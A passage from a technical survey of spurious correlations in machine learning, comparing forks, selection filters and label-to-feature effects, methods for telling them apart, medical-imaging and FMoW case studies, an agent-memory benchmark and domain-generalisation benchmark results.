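Data on C, S and Y from a single domain can only partly identify the mechanism. If C causes Y, a fork leaves C and S independent, while a filter or a label-to-feature effect makes them dependent, so a test of independence between C and S can detect a fork. The test can't distinguish a filter from a label-to-feature effect, because the two can produce identical joint distributions, as in the binary example. If Y causes C instead, a fork can also produce the same joint distribution as the other two. The test also requires measurements of C, which the model has yet to learn when the data are photographs or text.

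Confusing a filter with a label-to-feature effect does little harm, because both require the conditional constraint. Mistaking either for a fork is more harmful if C causes Y, because it leads to the marginal constraint instead.

### A rule that compares domains

Several domains provide more information, because a change in S has different consequences in each graph. Kaur and colleagues give a rule for a recorded spurious feature S, where X is the whole input:

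1. If Y ⊥ E given S, the mechanism is selection.
2. If not, but X ⊥ E given S and Y, it is a label-to-feature effect.
3. If both independences fail, it is a fork.

The first test asks whether samples with the same S have the same mix of labels in every domain. Under selection, the path is E → S → K ← Y, and conditioning on S blocks it even though the data are conditioned on K. In the collider dataset, for example, the collector keeps every sample with S = 1 and Y = 1 but only a third of those with S = 1 and Y = 0. The label is then 1 in 75% of the remaining samples with S = 1, however common S = 1 was before the filter.

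In the other two graphs, S is a collider between the domain and the label, so conditioning on S opens a path between them. The path is E → S ← Y when the label affects the feature, and E → S ← L → Y when there is a fork. Coloured MNIST fails the first test for this reason. A red digit has label 1 with probability 0.8 in one training domain and 0.9 in the other.

The second test distinguishes these two graphs. With a label-to-feature effect, the path from E to the input X is E → S ← Y ← C → X, and conditioning on Y blocks it. With a fork, the path is E → S ← L → Y ← C → X. Both S and Y are colliders on this path, so conditioning on them opens it.

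The resulting difference can be small. In the fork dataset, S equals L, and C is 1 in two thirds of the samples with S = 1 and Y = 1. In a second domain where S is an independent coin flip, the share is three quarters. A standard calculation suggests that detecting this difference with 80% probability, at the 5% significance level, takes about 460 such samples from each domain, even with exact measurements of C. If X is an image, the test must detect the difference among thousands of pixels.

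### Where the rule goes wrong

Kaur and colleagues state three conditions for the rule. C must have the same distribution in every domain, the dataset must record every spurious feature, and the ones correlated with the label must all share one mechanism. The graphs also imply that the domain acts on S directly and that every domain uses the same filter. The table applies the path rules to data that meet these conditions and data that don't.

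| Data | Y ⊥ E given S | X ⊥ E given S and Y | Answer from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same filter in every domain | Yes | Not needed | Selection |
| Filter differs between domains | No | Yes | Label-to-feature effect |
| Label-to-feature effect | No | Yes | Label-to-feature effect |
| Fork, domain changes S | No | No | Fork |
| Fork, domain changes L, and S equals L | Yes | Not needed | Selection |
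| Any mechanism, and C varies with the domain | No | No | Fork |

The last row is the most serious problem. If C varies with the domain, the domain is linked to the label through C → Y and to the input through C → X. Conditioning on S and Y doesn't block either link enough for the tests, so both independences fail and the rule always returns "fork". Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that observed data cannot distinguish the mechanisms in this case, and they ask the user to supply the mechanism, usually from knowledge of how the data was collected.

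C often varies with the domain. It does in the small NORB experiment, where the domains contain different toys, and adding E to the conditional constraint raised accuracy from 79.7% to 85.4%. In coloured MNIST, where the domains draw on the same kinds of digits, adding E made little difference (69.7% and 70.4%).

Filters that differ between domains cause a milder error, as in the synthetic selection data from Kaur and colleagues. Before they add label noise, 90% of samples with S = 4 have label 0 in one training domain, all of them do in the other, and none do in the test domain. The first test therefore fails, and the second indicates a label-to-feature effect, which is the wrong mechanism but still gives the right constraint.

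The rule thus detects selection mainly when the selection is harmless. If every domain applies the same filter after the domain has acted on S, P(Y | C, S) is the same in every domain, and a model that uses S remains correct. Models fail in a new domain because of filters that change between domains, and the rule misclassifies those filters.

The order of selection and intervention also matters. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) studies experiments that select their subjects before intervening on them, as when a drug trial enrols patients who already have a disease. Suppose someone builds the collider dataset and then, in a new domain, replaces half of the S values with coin flips. The probability that Y = 1 given S = 1 falls from 0.75 to 0.625, so the first test fails even though the filter hasn't changed.

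The fifth row shows a more harmful mistake. If domains differ in how common L is, and S is a perfect copy of L, then P(Y | S) stays constant and the rule returns "selection". In the fork dataset, applying the corresponding conditional constraint reduces accuracy to 50%.

Other features can also make the second test give the wrong result. Kaur and colleagues use a version of coloured MNIST that also rotates the digits, by 15° in one training domain and 60° in the other. The rule conditions only on colour and label, so the angle still identifies the domain and colour appears to come from a fork. Conditioning on the angle as well would not help, because each angle occurs in only one domain and the domains could not be compared at the same angle.

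### Learning the constraint along with the representation

In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Arman Behnam and Binghui Wang present SaCRL, a method that requires domain labels but no record of S. It selects one of Wang and Veitch's three graphs, each with its own constraint: anti-causal (H ⊥ E given Y), confounded descendant (Y ⊥ E given H) and confounded outcome (H ⊥ E).

None of SaCRL's three candidate graphs includes selection, so it cannot detect that a filter produced the correlation. Behnam and Wang call the graphs exhaustive, but only on the assumption that the domain acts through hidden confounders. If domains differed only in their filters, SaCRL would tend to choose the anti-causal graph even if C caused the label, because when the association is purely spurious, such data require the same constraint as anti-causal data.

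#### How SaCRL chooses

SaCRL uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) to measure how far the current embedding violates each constraint. HSIC is the squared MMD between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if independent. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the variables are independent. For the two conditional constraints, SaCRL first regresses out the conditioning variable, then computes the HSIC of the residuals. This works if the noise is additive and independent of the conditioning variable.

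If V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the three violations, the weight of constraint k is

α_k = exp(−βV_k) / [exp(−βV₁) + exp(−βV₂) + exp(−βV₃)].

Training raises β gradually, in some experiments from 1 to 50. With violations of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, the weights are 35%, 33% and 32% at β = 1, but 87%, 12% and 1% at β = 50. SaCRL can therefore explore all three constraints at first and then concentrate on the one the embedding can come closest to satisfying. After training, it reports the structure with the smallest violation.

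A constant embedding would satisfy all three constraints, so the objective also includes the prediction loss. Behnam and Wang's proof that an accurate embedding can satisfy only the true structure's constraint assumes faithfulness, which means that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. The probability of choosing the right structure is then at least

1 − 6 exp(−nη² / (2048κ⁴)),

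where n is the number of samples per domain, κ bounds the kernel and η is the smallest violation of a wrong constraint. With κ = 1 and η = 0.1, a guarantee of 95% requires about 980,000 samples per domain.

#### Error rates

The experiments needed far fewer samples. On synthetic data, SaCRL chose the intended structure in at least 89% of runs with 2,000 samples and at least 95% with 5,000. For the confounded-descendant structure, accuracy fell from 89.0% with three training domains to 71.5% with two.

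However, the synthetic data for the confounded outcome do not match their graph. According to the published equations, the hidden variable influences C instead of Y, and the spread of C differs between domains. Setting H = C then violates H ⊥ E, the supposedly correct constraint, and satisfies Y ⊥ E given H. This makes high accuracy on these data hard to interpret.

Five other datasets provide better evidence, because their structures come from published networks of medical and biological variables. SaCRL was right in 75% to 95% of 20 runs on each, but none of the five was anti-causal. Behnam and Wang kept a dataset only if the violation of the competing constraint exceeded five standard deviations of its distribution under independence, so these rates apply to fairly clear cases.

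On coloured MNIST, SaCRL identified the anti-causal structure in 92% of runs. Its accuracy in the test domain was 45.2%, which is higher than ERM's 27.2% but below the 50% that guessing would achieve. Behnam and Wang chose the penalty strength using accuracy in the test domain.

It is also unclear what the 92% measures. In the original coloured MNIST, the digit's shape has the same distribution and the same relation to the label in both training domains, so shape satisfies all three constraints. The uniqueness proof does not cover this case, because its anti-causal graph has a hidden variable that makes the label frequencies differ between domains.

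Knowing the constraint does not explain the improvement in accuracy either. CIRCE, which enforces the anti-causal constraint from the start, scored only 10.3%, about what a model relying on colour alone would score. SaCRL's advantage must come at least partly from other differences in training, such as its emphasis on the domains with the highest loss.

#### Signs that no candidate fits

SaCRL reports the gap between its two largest weights as a measure of confidence. On synthetic data with a known structure, its choice was correct in 41.7% of runs with a gap below 0.1 and in 95.0% of those with a gap above 0.5. This calibration assumes that one of the three candidates is true.

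A separate permutation test checks that assumption by shuffling the data to see how large a violation chance alone would produce. Behnam and Wang applied it to PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. The test rejected all three constraints whichever domain they held out. The closest structure was anti-causal when they held out paintings or sketches, and a confounded descendant when they held out photographs or cartoons.

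The permutation test can fail to detect that every candidate structure is wrong. In one simulation, X and Y influenced each other equally, so no candidate was correct, yet the average p-value was 0.181, which is normally too high to reject the best candidate. In the main experiment with the same kind of data, all five runs chose the confounded descendant, although its weight was almost equal to that of the anti-causal structure. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that the chosen structure is correct.

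### Finding a filter in one dataset

A filter can also leave a trace in the shape of a single dataset. The doctoral dissertation *Don't Confound Yourself* (Kaltenpoth, 2024) studies filters that keep a sample x only if a·x > 0, where a is an unknown vector and x includes a constant term. Such a filter cuts the data along a straight line or a plane.

The filter divides the probability density at every surviving point by the same constant, the overall chance of being kept. The ratio of the densities at any two surviving points therefore does not change. If the population belongs to a known exponential family, such as the normal distributions, enough of these ratios determine its parameters, and the edge of the data shows where the cut is. Kaltenpoth proves that the parameters and the cut are both identifiable if the filter removes some of the population but not all of it. If the filter is noisy,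 the proof covers only normal distributions with normal noise.

The shape of the joint distribution of a feature S and a label Y could distinguish a filter from a fork or a label-to-feature effect. Suppose S and Y are continuous and jointly normal in the population. A fork or a label-to-feature effect can make them correlated, in which case the data form a complete elliptical cloud. A linear filter removes one side of the cloud. An analyst can estimate the original distribution and check whether S and Y were correlated before the filter. The fork and the label-to-feature effect remain indistinguishable, because they can produce the same ellipse.

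The fitting method starts from random values and alternately improves its estimates of the population and the cut. Kaltenpoth gives no guarantee that it converges to the right answer.

A second method assumes a known kind of symmetry instead of a known family. A standard normal distribution, for example, looks the same when reflected around zero. If a filter removes everything below −1, about 16% of the population, the points above 1 no longer have mirror images. The method searches for the rotation that makes the rotated data most similar to the original data, using a kernel measure of similarity. It temporarily sets aside points whose rotated copies land far from any data, then improves the rotation and repeats. Finally, a linear classifier finds the boundary between the observed points and the rotated copies that landed in the empty region.

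Both methods depend on assumptions about a population that nobody has fully observed. A naturally asymmetric population can look exactly like a symmetric one with part of it missing. Binary variables make the problem harder, because the joint distribution of two binary variables consists of only four frequencies, and an effect of the label on the feature can produce any four. The filter in the collider dataset is also nonlinear, since it favours the samples in which S and Y agree, and no straight line separates (0, 0) and (1, 1) from (0, 1) and (1, 0).

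Finding hidden common causes in a single dataset is difficult even when researchers rule out filters. In simulations with 50 observed variables, Kaltenpoth measured how well several methods identified the variables affected by each hidden cause, using the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect recovery. His own method scored 0.35 with one hidden cause and 0.19 with five. The best competing method scored 0.23 with one and 0.03 with five.

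He also considers several datasets together. If causal mechanisms are independent, they should change independently between datasets, so mechanisms that repeatedly change together suggest a hidden variable that affects both. For S and Y, this pattern would seem to support a fork, but it would not exclude selection, because a change in the filter's rule could also alter the distribution of S and its relation to Y at the same time.

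### Allowing for hidden causes and filters together

Fast Causal Inference (FCI), an established algorithm, allows for both hidden confounders and selection. It tests many conditional independences and keeps every graph consistent with the results. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2025) explains that, without assumptions about the form of the distributions, no method can learn more from conditional independences than FCI does. Better independence tests could reduce its errors, but they could not separate mechanisms that imply the same independences.

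Newer methods therefore add other kinds of information. *When Selection Meets Intervention* uses soft interventions, which change how a variable responds to its causes without fixing its value. Its algorithm does not require a list of the variables that the interventions changed. This resembles domain generalisation, where a new domain changes part of the system and researchers may not know which part. The algorithm identifies causal relations and selection mechanisms only up to an equivalence class, a set of graphs that are equally consistent with the data.

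The order of events can also help identify the mechanism, because a later event cannot cause an earlier one. *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data* (2024) gives a condition under which the selection structure can be identified from observed sequences without assuming a form for the distributions. One of its examples is a dataset of market activity that includes only days on which two quantities both exceed a threshold. Most image datasets have no comparable order, because a photograph's background and label are supplied together.

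*Causal Discovery Under Hard Selection Bias* (2026) needs no interventions or sequences and allows non-linear relations and non-normal noise. It uses score matching, which estimates the gradient of the log density. If a filter keeps everything inside a region and nothing outside it, the gradient inside that region is the same as in the full population, for the same reason that Kaltenpoth's density ratios are unchanged. This helps recover the causal graph among observed variables. In a photograph, however, C and S are not separate observed variables until someone or something extracts them.

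Sometimes a full causal graph is unnecessary. *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (2026) looks only for the direct causes and effects of one target variable, and allows for both hidden causes and selection. With the label as the target, this approach could show that the label directly affects the feature S. If it found no direct link, either a fork or selection on a collider could still explain the correlation.

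Many other discovery algorithms allow for hidden common causes but assume no selection. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024) shows that some of their results still have a causal meaning if a filter was present, as long as we read the graph as describing the selected population. These graphs contain only ordinary arrows and double-headed edges, which normally stand for hidden common causes. If a filter alone produces the correlation between S and Y, it can appear as a double-headed edge between them, even though they have no common cause.

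## Collection records of real datasets and agent memories

Collection records can supply information that the independence tests lack, because they may show who chose the samples and by what rule. Chest X-rays are a well-documented case, in which researchers have traced several classifier failures to particular hospitals, archives and treatments.

### Chest X-rays from several hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 radiographs from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the radiographs from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A network could also identify the source of more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images.

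A model can score well at detecting pneumonia just by recognising which hospital an image came from. In the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH data, 91% of the pneumonia cases come from Mount Sinai and 80% of the other images come from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image therefore has an AUC (the chance that a random positive case outranks a random negative one) of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule. Their network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

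The hospital corresponds to L here, although the dataset records it. The hospital determines the scanner and the markings on the image, and the population it serves determines how common pneumonia is. Some arrows may run the other way, since illness also affects which hospital and ward a patient goes to.

Zech and colleagues then built five cohorts that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test data. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, it did better on its own test data, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. These cohorts contain a collider, because the researchers chose patients by hospital and diagnosis together. Selecting patients this way reproduced the kind of failure seen in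 the natural data, so the mechanism can't be identified from the failure alone.

### COVID-19 cases and controls from different archives

Early COVID-19 research often pooled positive and negative radiographs from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated such a dataset with 408 positive radiographs from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Networks trained on it lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from Spain. One cue they used was the style of the marker that labels the left or right side of the body. When the researchers swapped markers between positive and negative images, the predicted odds of COVID-19 changed accordingly.

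DeGrave and colleagues call this confounding, but the dataset is built by selection. It includes positive images from one archive and negative images from the other. Archive and diagnosis therefore jointly determine whether an image is included (K), and the marker style S depends on the archive.

Neither constraint helps when each label's images come from a different archive. An embedding that is independent of the archive can't predict the label, and every embedding satisfies the conditional constraint because all images with the same label come from the same archive. Fixing this requires other data, such as negative images from the archive that supplied the positives, or edits that remove the cue.

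DeGrave and colleagues' networks also did poorly on outside data when both classes came from the same region. The positive images came from a hospital system in Valencia and the negative ones from a single hospital in the region. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals, one of which was BIMCV, the source of the Valencia positives. This is consistent with the poor performance having been caused by combining images from different sources, although sharpness and contrast are only two of many possible cues.

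### The patient's position

A patient's position during a scan can predict the diagnosis even within one hospital. Kaur and colleagues cite a case in which patients scanned lying down were more likely to be ill, and they classify position as confounded. Severity is a natural candidate for L, since it can affect both position and diagnosis. But if the label is only whether the patient has an infection, severity is partly an effect of the label, and the path is Y → severity → S. General frailty would still be a common cause, because frail people fall ill more easily and find it harder to stand.

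Pooling can enlarge this correlation. Suppose the share of patients who lie down is as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Ill patients | Well patients |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital ward | 90% | 60% |
| Walk-in clinic | 40% | 10% |

The difference between ill and well patients is 30 percentage points in both places. Pooling ill patients from the ward with well patients from the clinic increases the difference to 80 points, 50 of which come from the pooling. A researcher can't calculate this split from the pooled dataset, because it contains only the 90% and the 10%. That would require radiographs of well patients on the ward or ill patients at the clinic.

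The part of the spurious correlation that comes from the patients can persist at a new hospital, which makes it harder to detect. DeGrave and colleagues found a difference in positioning between positive and negative images in both of their datasets. A model can therefore pass an external test partly by recognising how patients were positioned. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* still lists positioning and text annotations among the cues that mislead X-ray models, and notes that adding more data does not necessarily help.

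### Chest drains and a deliberate filter

Some medical shortcuts arise because the label causes the feature, without a common cause or a filter. For example, doctors commonly treat pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest drain that is clearly visible on a radiograph. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains that a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease.

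The same paper describes a method that doesn't need a record of S. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, provides 120 features that distinguish images with pneumothorax from those without it. A language model then scores how spurious each feature looks, without access to drain labels. The method can replace a missing list of drains, but a feature's appearance doesn't show whether a treatment, a common cause or a filter linked it to the disease.

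Other studies use the word "confounder" for a filter on the data. In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They sub-sampled the training images so that 90% of the images with each label came from a particular sex and a particular age group. Sex, age and diagnosis together determined which images stayed, which makes selection a collider.

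An ordinary network was 82.6% accurate on data with the training correlation and 42.6% accurate when the correlation was reversed. Resampling the under-represented groups changed these figures to 77.7% and 70.3%, which fits the earlier result that reweighting can undo a filter. MIMM-X, which penalises dependence between the features used for the disease and those used for sex and age, scored 86.3% and 70.4%. Its penalty is a marginal constraint, which doesn't suit a filter. If training had strictly enforced this constraint for sex, accuracy on the correlated data could not have exceeded 60% with balanced classes, so the constraint evidently held only loosely.

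### Mechanisms assigned to public benchmarks

Kaur and colleagues classify five public datasets by how an attribute relates to the label. Three are the *WILDS* versions, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) prepared for domain generalisation.

| Dataset and task | Attribute | Assigned relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW: land use from satellite images | Year | Independent | The year of an image is unrelated to land use |
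| FMoW | Region | Fork | Ease of collection favoured some regions for some categories |
| Camelyon17: tumours in tissue images | Hospital | Independent | Hospitals differ in staining and imaging |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | Demographic group | Fork | Biases may link groups to toxicity |
| MNLI: relation between two sentences | Negation words | Label-to-feature effect | Negation results from the contradiction label |
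| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | Label-to-feature effect | The makers chose backgrounds to match the birds |

None of these attributes is classified as selected. The entries for MNLI and Waterbirds are the best supported, because in both datasets the label came before the attribute.

In Camelyon17, the hospital is independent of the label only if tumours are about equally common in the images from each hospital, which anyone can check by counting labels. The chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH would fail this check badly. The hospital can therefore be independent of the label in one dataset and strongly predict it in another.

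The case for a fork in CivilComments is weaker, since Kaur and colleagues say only that there could be biases. If annotators are quicker to call a comment toxic when it mentions a certain group, the mention affects the label directly (S → Y). If some news topics attract both hostile comments and mentions of that group, the topic is a common cause (L). If moderators deleted comments before anyone copied the archive, their decisions are a collider (K). To choose between these explanations, we would need the annotators' instructions, the article each comment was posted on and the moderation log.

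#### Was region in FMoW selected?

FMoW stands for Functional Map of the World. In the WILDS version, as *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) describes, a domain is defined by the year and region of an image. Kaur and colleagues reject selection for region because, they say, nobody decided to photograph a region on the basis of the label. But the account by the dataset's makers, Christie, Fendley and colleagues (2017), in *Functional Map of the World*, suggests that the label did influence which images entered:

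1. They found candidate locations for each category in maps annotated by volunteers.
2. They removed close neighbours and capped the number of locations for categories with a severely skewed geography.
3. They asked crowd workers to confirm that each category was visible in the satellite image.
4. They removed cloudy images, about 30% of the candidates.

Category and region jointly affected several of these steps. Most barn tags in the volunteer maps were in Europe, so a barn elsewhere was less likely to enter the dataset. The initial search found 1,938 viable wind farm locations in the United States, but the final dataset has few American wind farms. Crowd workers rejected many of these locations, probably because thin towers are hard to see from directly above. In both cases, K has arrows from the label and from the region or something that varies with it.

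This doesn't rule out a fork. Climate and wealth influence both what people build and the vegetation and building materials around it, so they could be L even if the dataset included every site on Earth. However, Kaur and colleagues justify the fork by ease of collection, which describes a process of selection. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* attributes all correlations introduced by sampling to selection bias, which would put the over-representation of regions under K.

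The resulting correlations are strong for some categories. Christie and colleagues trained a model on metadata such as location, time and the size of the marked area, without the images. Its F1 score for flooded roads was 0.625, compared with 0.296 for a network that used only the images. The metadata model scored 0.540 for wind farms and zero for electric substations. These scores don't isolate the effect of region, because the model also used other metadata.

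The choice between a fork and selection affects the constraint only if C causes Y, as in Kaur and colleagues' graph. If the function of a site instead shapes how it looks from above, the task is anti-causal and the conditional constraint fits under both a fork and selection. For FMoW, deciding whether the task is causal or anti-causal may therefore be more useful than settling the dispute over region.

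### Memories stored by language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can collect a dataset of its own by storing notes on past tasks and retrieving them when a similar task comes up. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) presents a benchmark of spurious correlations in such memories, divided into three types:

- **Observed confounding:** The log records L. In household tasks, for example, the type of task affects both whether the agent visits the fridge first and whether it succeeds. The correlation between the two was 0.62, but only 0.03 after conditioning on task type.
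- **Unobserved confounding:** The log omits L. A well-tuned agent may both explore in a spiral and succeed more often, without any record of how well tuned it is.
- **Collider bias:** The rule for storing or retrieving notes is K.

Choosing which notes to store by task outcome can create a collider. Suppose an agent completes 400 tasks. Half of them succeed, and half involve a rare object, independently of success. The agent stores a note if the task succeeded or involved a rare object, so it stores 300 notes. Half of the 200 notes that mention a rare object record a success, compared with all of the other 100. In the agent's memory, rare objects therefore appear to make success less likely, although they made no difference across the 400 tasks. The paper's proposed remedy includes storing notes according to their novelty and never their outcome, which removes one of the collider's two causes.

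One of the benchmark's collider examples seems to have the wrong sign. In it, a product can reach the top three search results by meeting the customer's requirements or by being cheap, and the mistaken inference is that a cheap product near the top meets the requirements. If either advantage is enough, cheap products near the top are less likely to meet the requirements than other products there, because their low price already explains their rank. The correlation is positive only if being both cheap and suitable raises the chance of a top rank by more than the two separate effects multiplied together.

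#### Design and results

The benchmark contains 21,972 spurious pairs from four task sets: ALFWorld (household tasks), ScienceWorld (science experiments), LoCoMo (long conversations) and WebShop (online shopping). The researchers planted the spurious patterns in the agents' memories and left the tasks unchanged. They tested three language models (Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.6 and Mistral Small 3.2) with four memory systems. A-Mem and Mem0 retrieve notes by similarity, while G-Memory and AriGraph organise them in a graph.

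The table shows results for Qwen3.6, first without a memory and then with AriGraph. The last three columns give the percentage of cases in which the agent relied on the spurious pattern.

| Task set | Accuracy on clean tasks | Observed confounding | Unobserved confounding | Collider bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 51.9 → 86.2 | 10.6 → 52.7 | 7.3 → 77.4 | 15.8 → 45.8 |
| ScienceWorld | 38.1 → 69.3 | 11.7 → 47.5 | 21.4 → 58.9 | 9.6 → 74.6 |
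| LoCoMo | 27.4 → 74.1 | 7.9 → 61.3 | 12.6 → 88.2 | 18.5 → 51.4 |
| WebShop | 29.7 → 83.5 | 14.3 → 63.8 | 8.9 → 52.1 | 11.7 → 86.4 |

Memory made the agent much more accurate on clean tasks but also much more likely to follow a spurious pattern. *The Trap of Trajectory* concludes that unobserved confounding usually misled agents most, and attributes this to the fact that no recorded variable could be used to filter the notes. With Llama 4, unobserved confounding misled agents most in 12 of the 16 combinations of memory system and task set. With Qwen3.6, it did so in only 8, and collider bias did so in 7.

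The boundary between these types also depends on what the log contains. The published algorithm looks for a collider only after checking for unobserved confounding, which it assigns to any pair of variables with no recorded common cause and no recorded path between them. It could therefore attribute a correlation caused by an unrecorded filter to unobserved confounding.

The percentages measure reliance on planted memories, not generalisation to new domains. They also do not show how often such patterns arise in ordinary use, because the researchers decided what to plant.

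### What records can and cannot establish

The most useful evidence of a filter is a record of what it removed. The agent benchmark checks for collider bias by comparing the stored notes with a sample that includes notes the storage rule would have rejected. If the correlation disappears in the fuller sample, the rule produced it. Agent developers can log every rejected note, but image dataset creators often publish only what they kept. The count of 1,938 candidate wind farms in FMoW is valuable because it gives some information about the sample before filtering.

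Records are less conclusive about a common cause, because they can suggest candidates for L but can't show that the list is complete. PadChest, for example, is a collection of X-rays from a single Spanish hospital. In the training data used in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026), pneumothorax appears in 0.64% of the images from one make of scanner and 0.08% of those from the other, while the rates of enlarged hearts are similar (9.3% and 8.7%). Perhaps emergency patients mostly went to one scanner, or perhaps the hospital used the two in different years. The scanner's name alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

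Records can also be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images from the NIH collection and found that three automatically labelled "no drain" did contain one. They also found a skull X-ray in PadChest labelled with lung disease. An error in S matters for any method that compares groups with and without S, even if the assumed mechanism is correct.

A fork and a filter can also act on the same dataset. In their last experiment, Fay and colleagues used sub-sampling to link sex with pleural effusion, but left the natural correlations with age and other lung diseases in place. FMoW probably combines both mechanisms too. If it does, and C causes Y, neither constraint holds.

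A good record may let us undo the filter. If FMoW had reported the share of candidates kept for each category and region, we could use those shares to reweight the images and then treat the remaining correlation as a fork. This works only if rejection was random within each category and region. If the crowd workers rejected every wind farm seen from directly above, for example, reweighting the remaining images could not teach a model what those wind farms looked like.

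## Benchmark comparisons of methods built on each assumption

Some training methods assume a fork and others a collider, and researchers have compared both kinds with ordinary training on shared benchmarks. The published scores are weak evidence of which mechanism is more common, because the methods often work for reasons unrelated to their stated mechanism and most of the benchmark datasets contain little spurious correlation.

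The usual benchmark for image classifiers is DomainBed, a suite of seven datasets. Researchers hold out one domain, train on the others, repeat this for each domain and average the accuracies. They normally choose settings such as the learning rate using images set aside from the training domains, since nobody has labels from a new domain.

### Causal Balancing

Wang, Saxon and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization*, remove the correlation between S and Y by choosing which images enter each training batch. They assume that the label and a hidden variable, which plays the role of S, together produce the image by a process that is the same in every domain. Only the correlation between S and Y changes. The method has three steps:

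1. Train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Here the network also receives the label, so the numbers can describe what the label leaves out, such as colour. They serve as the estimate of S.
2. For each image, use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of every label given S in that domain. Statisticians call this list of probabilities a propensity score.
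3. For each image in a batch, add *a* images that have different labels but nearly the same propensity score.

If there are m labels and the matches are exact, the new probability of a label given S is

[a + (m − a − 1) P(Y | S)] / [(a + 1)(m − 1)].

If 90% of red images share one of ten labels, one match per image lowers this share to 46%, and nine matches lower it to 10%, at which point colour no longer predicts the label. In practice, using more matches also brings in worse ones. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of matches per image, *a*, then levelled off and fell slightly.

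The autoencoder can recover S only if the data contain enough combinations of label and training domain. The proof requires more than nk combinations, where n is the number of dimensions of S and k is the number of statistics that describe each dimension (two for a normal distribution). VLCS has five labels and three training domains, which give 15 combinations, enough for up to seven dimensions. OfficeHome has 65 labels and 195 combinations, enough for up to 97.

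Causal Balancing doesn't require a fork, although matching comes from medical statistics, where S would be a patient characteristic that forms a fork by affecting both the treatment and the outcome. Wang and colleagues leave the direction between S and Y open, and in their coloured MNIST example the label determines the colour. In their graph, Y and S cause the image X, so P(X | Y, S) is the same whether a common cause, a filter on S and Y, or the label itself produced the correlation. Making S and Y independent therefore works in all of these cases, although it created a new bias in the causal fork dataset.

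The table gives accuracy in the held-out domains, with and without balancing.

| Dataset | What differs between domains | ERM | Balanced ERM | CORAL | Balanced CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | How often colour matches the label | 51.5 | 60.1 | 51.5 | 66.6 |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits | 98.0 | 97.7 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 77.5 | 76.1 | 78.8 | 76.4 |
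| PACS | Photograph, painting, cartoon or sketch | 85.5 | 86.1 | 86.2 | 86.7 |
| OfficeHome | Style of the image | 66.5 | 67.1 | 68.7 | 69.6 |
| TerraIncognita | Location of the wildlife camera | 46.1 | 48.0 | 47.6 | 47.0 |
| DomainNet | Style of the image | 40.9 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 43.9 |
| Average | | 66.6 | 68.2 | 67.5 | 69.7 |

Balanced CORAL had the highest average of the methods Wang and colleagues compared, but most of the improvement from balancing comes from coloured MNIST. Over the other six datasets, balancing raises the average by only 0.5 points for ERM and 0.1 points for CORAL.

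On coloured MNIST, balancing raised ERM's accuracy from 10.0% to 37.6% and CORAL's from 9.9% to 57.2% when the colours reversed in the test domain. Both are still below the 75% achievable from shape alone. In rotated MNIST there is nothing to balance, because every digit in a domain has the same angle, whatever its label. So the method helps most on a dataset whose correlation comes from the label's effect on a feature.

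### Bridge and front-door adjustment

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume a fork in *Bridge*, a study of object detectors, which locate and name objects in an image. In one example, a detector trained on about 3,000 street scenes mistakes a bicycle near pedestrians for a rider. They attribute such errors to a common cause L, such as lighting or the tendency of some objects to appear together, that affects both the image features X and the label.

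If L is unobserved, nobody can adjust for it directly. Front-door adjustment instead uses an intermediate variable M. It requires that X affects Y only through M, and that L affects M only through X. Then

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(Y | x′, m) P(x′).

The inner sum measures how M affects Y while keeping the usual mix of X, and therefore of L. The outer sum accounts for how X affects M.

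Suppose L is a fair coin, X copies L with probability 0.8, and M copies X with probability 0.9. Y then copies either M or L with equal probability. In the observed data, Y is 1 in 85% of samples with X = 1 and 15% of those with X = 0, a difference of 70 percentage points. The inner sum for Y = 1 is 0.75 if M = 1 and 0.25 if M = 0. This gives 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.70, for X = 1, and 0.30 for X = 0. The difference between these, 40 points, is the true effect of X, and the calculation doesn't use L.

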